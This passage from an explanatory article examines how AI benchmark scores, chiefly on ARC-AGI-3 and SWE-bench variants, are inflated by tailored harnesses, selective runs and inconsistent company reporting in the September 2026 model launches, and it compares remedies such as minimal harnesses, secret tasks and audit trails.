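Chollet and the builders could both be right, because he was describing the agent and they were describing the framework. But Chollet also has a more basic objection to such harnesses. According to The Decoder, he argues that general intelligence means being able to solve any new task independently. Ordinary people solve these games without instructions, so a truly general AI should not need instructions either. That is a reasonable standard for artificial general intelligence, but it doesn't settle which harnesses are too specific to support a more modest claim. Another user in the discussion complained that ARC Prize's paper never defines exactly what counts as too specific.

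One possible criterion is whether the prompt contains knowledge of the tasks. The official prompt contains almost none, while critics in the discussion said Symbolica's contained a great deal. Anyone can apply this test to a published prompt, but it misses a lot of tailoring. A builder who tries fifty ways of storing past moves on the public games and keeps the best has tailored the agent to those games, even if the prompt says nothing about them. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* also treats a hand-picked choice of tools as possible overfitting.

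OpenAI's defence of its settings suggests a second criterion, which is whether everyone can use the harness. Any developer can turn on retained reasoning and compaction, and ChatGPT and Codex already use both, so a score with these settings reflects what customers get. But being available to everyone doesn't make a harness general, since Symbolica published its code too, and ARC Prize released a harness that replays human solutions. A more useful criterion is whether people use the same harness for all their other work, which is true of OpenAI's settings but not of a prompt written for grid games.

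Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, a commercial model qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if its provider earns more than $10 million a month. The policy's rationale is that having paying customers with varied needs should discourage a provider from overfitting to a benchmark. This may help, but models from large companies have still memorised answers from SWE-bench Verified.

The most direct test is whether the harness improves results in other domains. There is some evidence that Agentica does. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a 350-line agent, built on the same framework, that raised GPT-5.2's score by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of non-interactive grid puzzles. However, those puzzles are similar to the games, and a different agent solved them.

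If a harness raises scores in one domain but not in others, that is only weak evidence that it is tailored to that domain. Better memory helps in a game with hundreds of moves and may do nothing for a short bug fix, but that would not make it specific to games. A gain in other domains is good evidence that a harness is general. To claim general capability, builders should at least run the whole agent unchanged on work they did not tune it for.

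### One minimal harness for every model

SWE-bench, which tests software repair, has a similar division. Its main leaderboard accepts any harness, but its team also compares models in one minimal harness. Builders cannot gain points in that comparison with a better file viewer or an extra round of testing, so it is more useful for choosing a model.

A leaderboard that leaves out gains from an agent's interface, like the 7 points that SWE-agent's gave GPT-4 Turbo, is less useful to someone who wants to know how much software AI can repair.

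A fixed harness does not end tailoring, because companies can train their models to suit it, as Pi and colleagues did for Terminal-Bench. Such training is easier when the harness is also public, since everyone knows in advance which prompt and commands the test will use.

The main objection is that a minimal harness is also a choice that favours some models. For example, a harness that discards private reasoning handicaps a model trained to rely on it, as GPT-5's results in OpenHands-Versa suggested. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings their users have.

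ARC Prize answers that its two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the foundation thinks a future general AI should succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own features. Reporting both is sensible, but it means paying for more runs. The adapter scores are also harder to compare across companies, because each company designs its own features.

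### What other remedies prevent and cost

Organisers can also change the tasks, the testers or the amount of information they publish:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Tuning on the test tasks | Outsiders cannot check the tasks for faults |
| Fresh tasks | Memorised answers and tuning on old tasks | Less time for checking, and harder comparisons over time |
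| Held-out domains | Presenting skill in one field as general ability | New tasks and graders for every field |
| Outside evaluators | Developers choosing the most flattering run | Money, and dependence on companies for access |
| Audit trails | Hidden faults and undisclosed conditions | Staff time, and published details that builders can exploit |

ARC Prize's policy shows how much work it takes to keep a test secret. To test a commercial model, the foundation has to send the benchmark's games to the company's servers, so it requires the company to retain no data. It also leaves web search off. Because some tasks may leak anyway, it plans a new version about once a year.

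As a further check, ARC Prize verifies an outside team's result only if the scores on the public and private games are close enough, which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 points. But ARC Prize has given opposite accounts of which set is harder. In its April paper, it called the private games significantly more difficult, but it now says in its policy that the public games are harder than the private set it uses for commercial models. Sol's scores of 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones fit the earlier account. Testers cannot tell how much of a gap comes from overfitting unless they know how large the gap would be for an agent that wasn't tailored to the benchmark.

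Keeping tasks secret also makes faulty ones harder to find. OpenAI could estimate that 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken because it could read them. Only the organisers can check the secret parts this way.

Fresh tasks avoid some of this, since organisers can publish them after use. But SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench show how hard it is to check the quality of new tasks when they are added quickly. Held-out domains are the only remedy in the table that directly tests a claim of general ability, but they are rare because somebody has to build them.

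Outside evaluators can correct a one-sided announcement. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced, despite Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Such tests are expensive, and each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize's policy limits the cost to $10,000 per run, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it lists only systems below that amount.

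Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they test. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company's results. Three outside academics review its policy but not every result.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the organisers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The organisers would also publish a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

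OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro shows why this would help. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings but no labels for individual tasks, so others cannot exclude the broken tasks and recalculate scores. Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1% on Expert-SWE but disclosed nothing about the test's contents.

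An audit trail does not stop builders from tailoring an agent, and it could even help them. A builder could write a narrow prompt from a published list of the function names that tests expect. To expose tailoring, the trail would have to cover the agent too, including its full prompt, the tasks its builders used during development and the number of versions they tried. Readers who knew that a score was the best of 50 versions could allow for a few points of luck.

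### The September 2026 launches

Within one week in September 2026, four companies published scores on DeepSWE. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, warns that the companies tested under different and only partly disclosed conditions, so the scores did not come from one controlled experiment. The top three models would be hard to separate even in a fair test. If the companies used version 1.1, which has 113 tasks, they were less than two tasks apart.

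The companies also used existing scores for one another's models in their comparison tables. Google and Meta took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard and said so. OpenAI's table repeated a row of four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Anthropic's announcement and added Google's score for Gemini. Marie doesn't object to reusing published results if the conditions match. But a company may test its new model in the latest harness at the highest reasoning setting, then compare the score with a rival's older or less carefully prepared result.

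For some models, two companies published very different scores on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta and Anthropic both put Opus ahead of Sol on AutomationBench, but a reader who took Sol's score from Meta and Opus's from Anthropic would conclude that Sol was 20 points better. The companies may have used different test versions, harnesses, tools or budgets, and without those details nobody can tell which difference mattered. OpenAI also updated its Codex harness when it released Astra, so a customer who got better results in Codex afterward could not tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

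Some figures changed after publication. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered results. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run. If so, launch tables should include that uncertainty.

Research papers can have the opposite problem, because they often test systems well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. Starace summarises their main result as a median gap of 10.85 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between what the papers tested and the frontier at the time. A paper's finding that AI cannot do something may therefore have been out of date when the researchers ran their tests, though the gap does not measure tailoring.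 Readers need to know the model, its settings, the harness and the date to recognise either kind of error.

### One score, written up twice

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the wording of a claim matters. Many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. Astra had used the Provider Adapter and Sol the minimal harness. An overclaim based on these numbers might read:

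GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model.

The first sentence compares different harnesses and gives only the best of Astra's six reasoning settings with the adapter. The second extends a result on grid games to every kind of task. The evidence supports a longer claim:

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games. In a minimal harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, depending on the reasoning setting. Models have become much better at working out unfamiliar games of this kind. However, these scores do not measure how well Astra handles work without fixed rules and clear goals.
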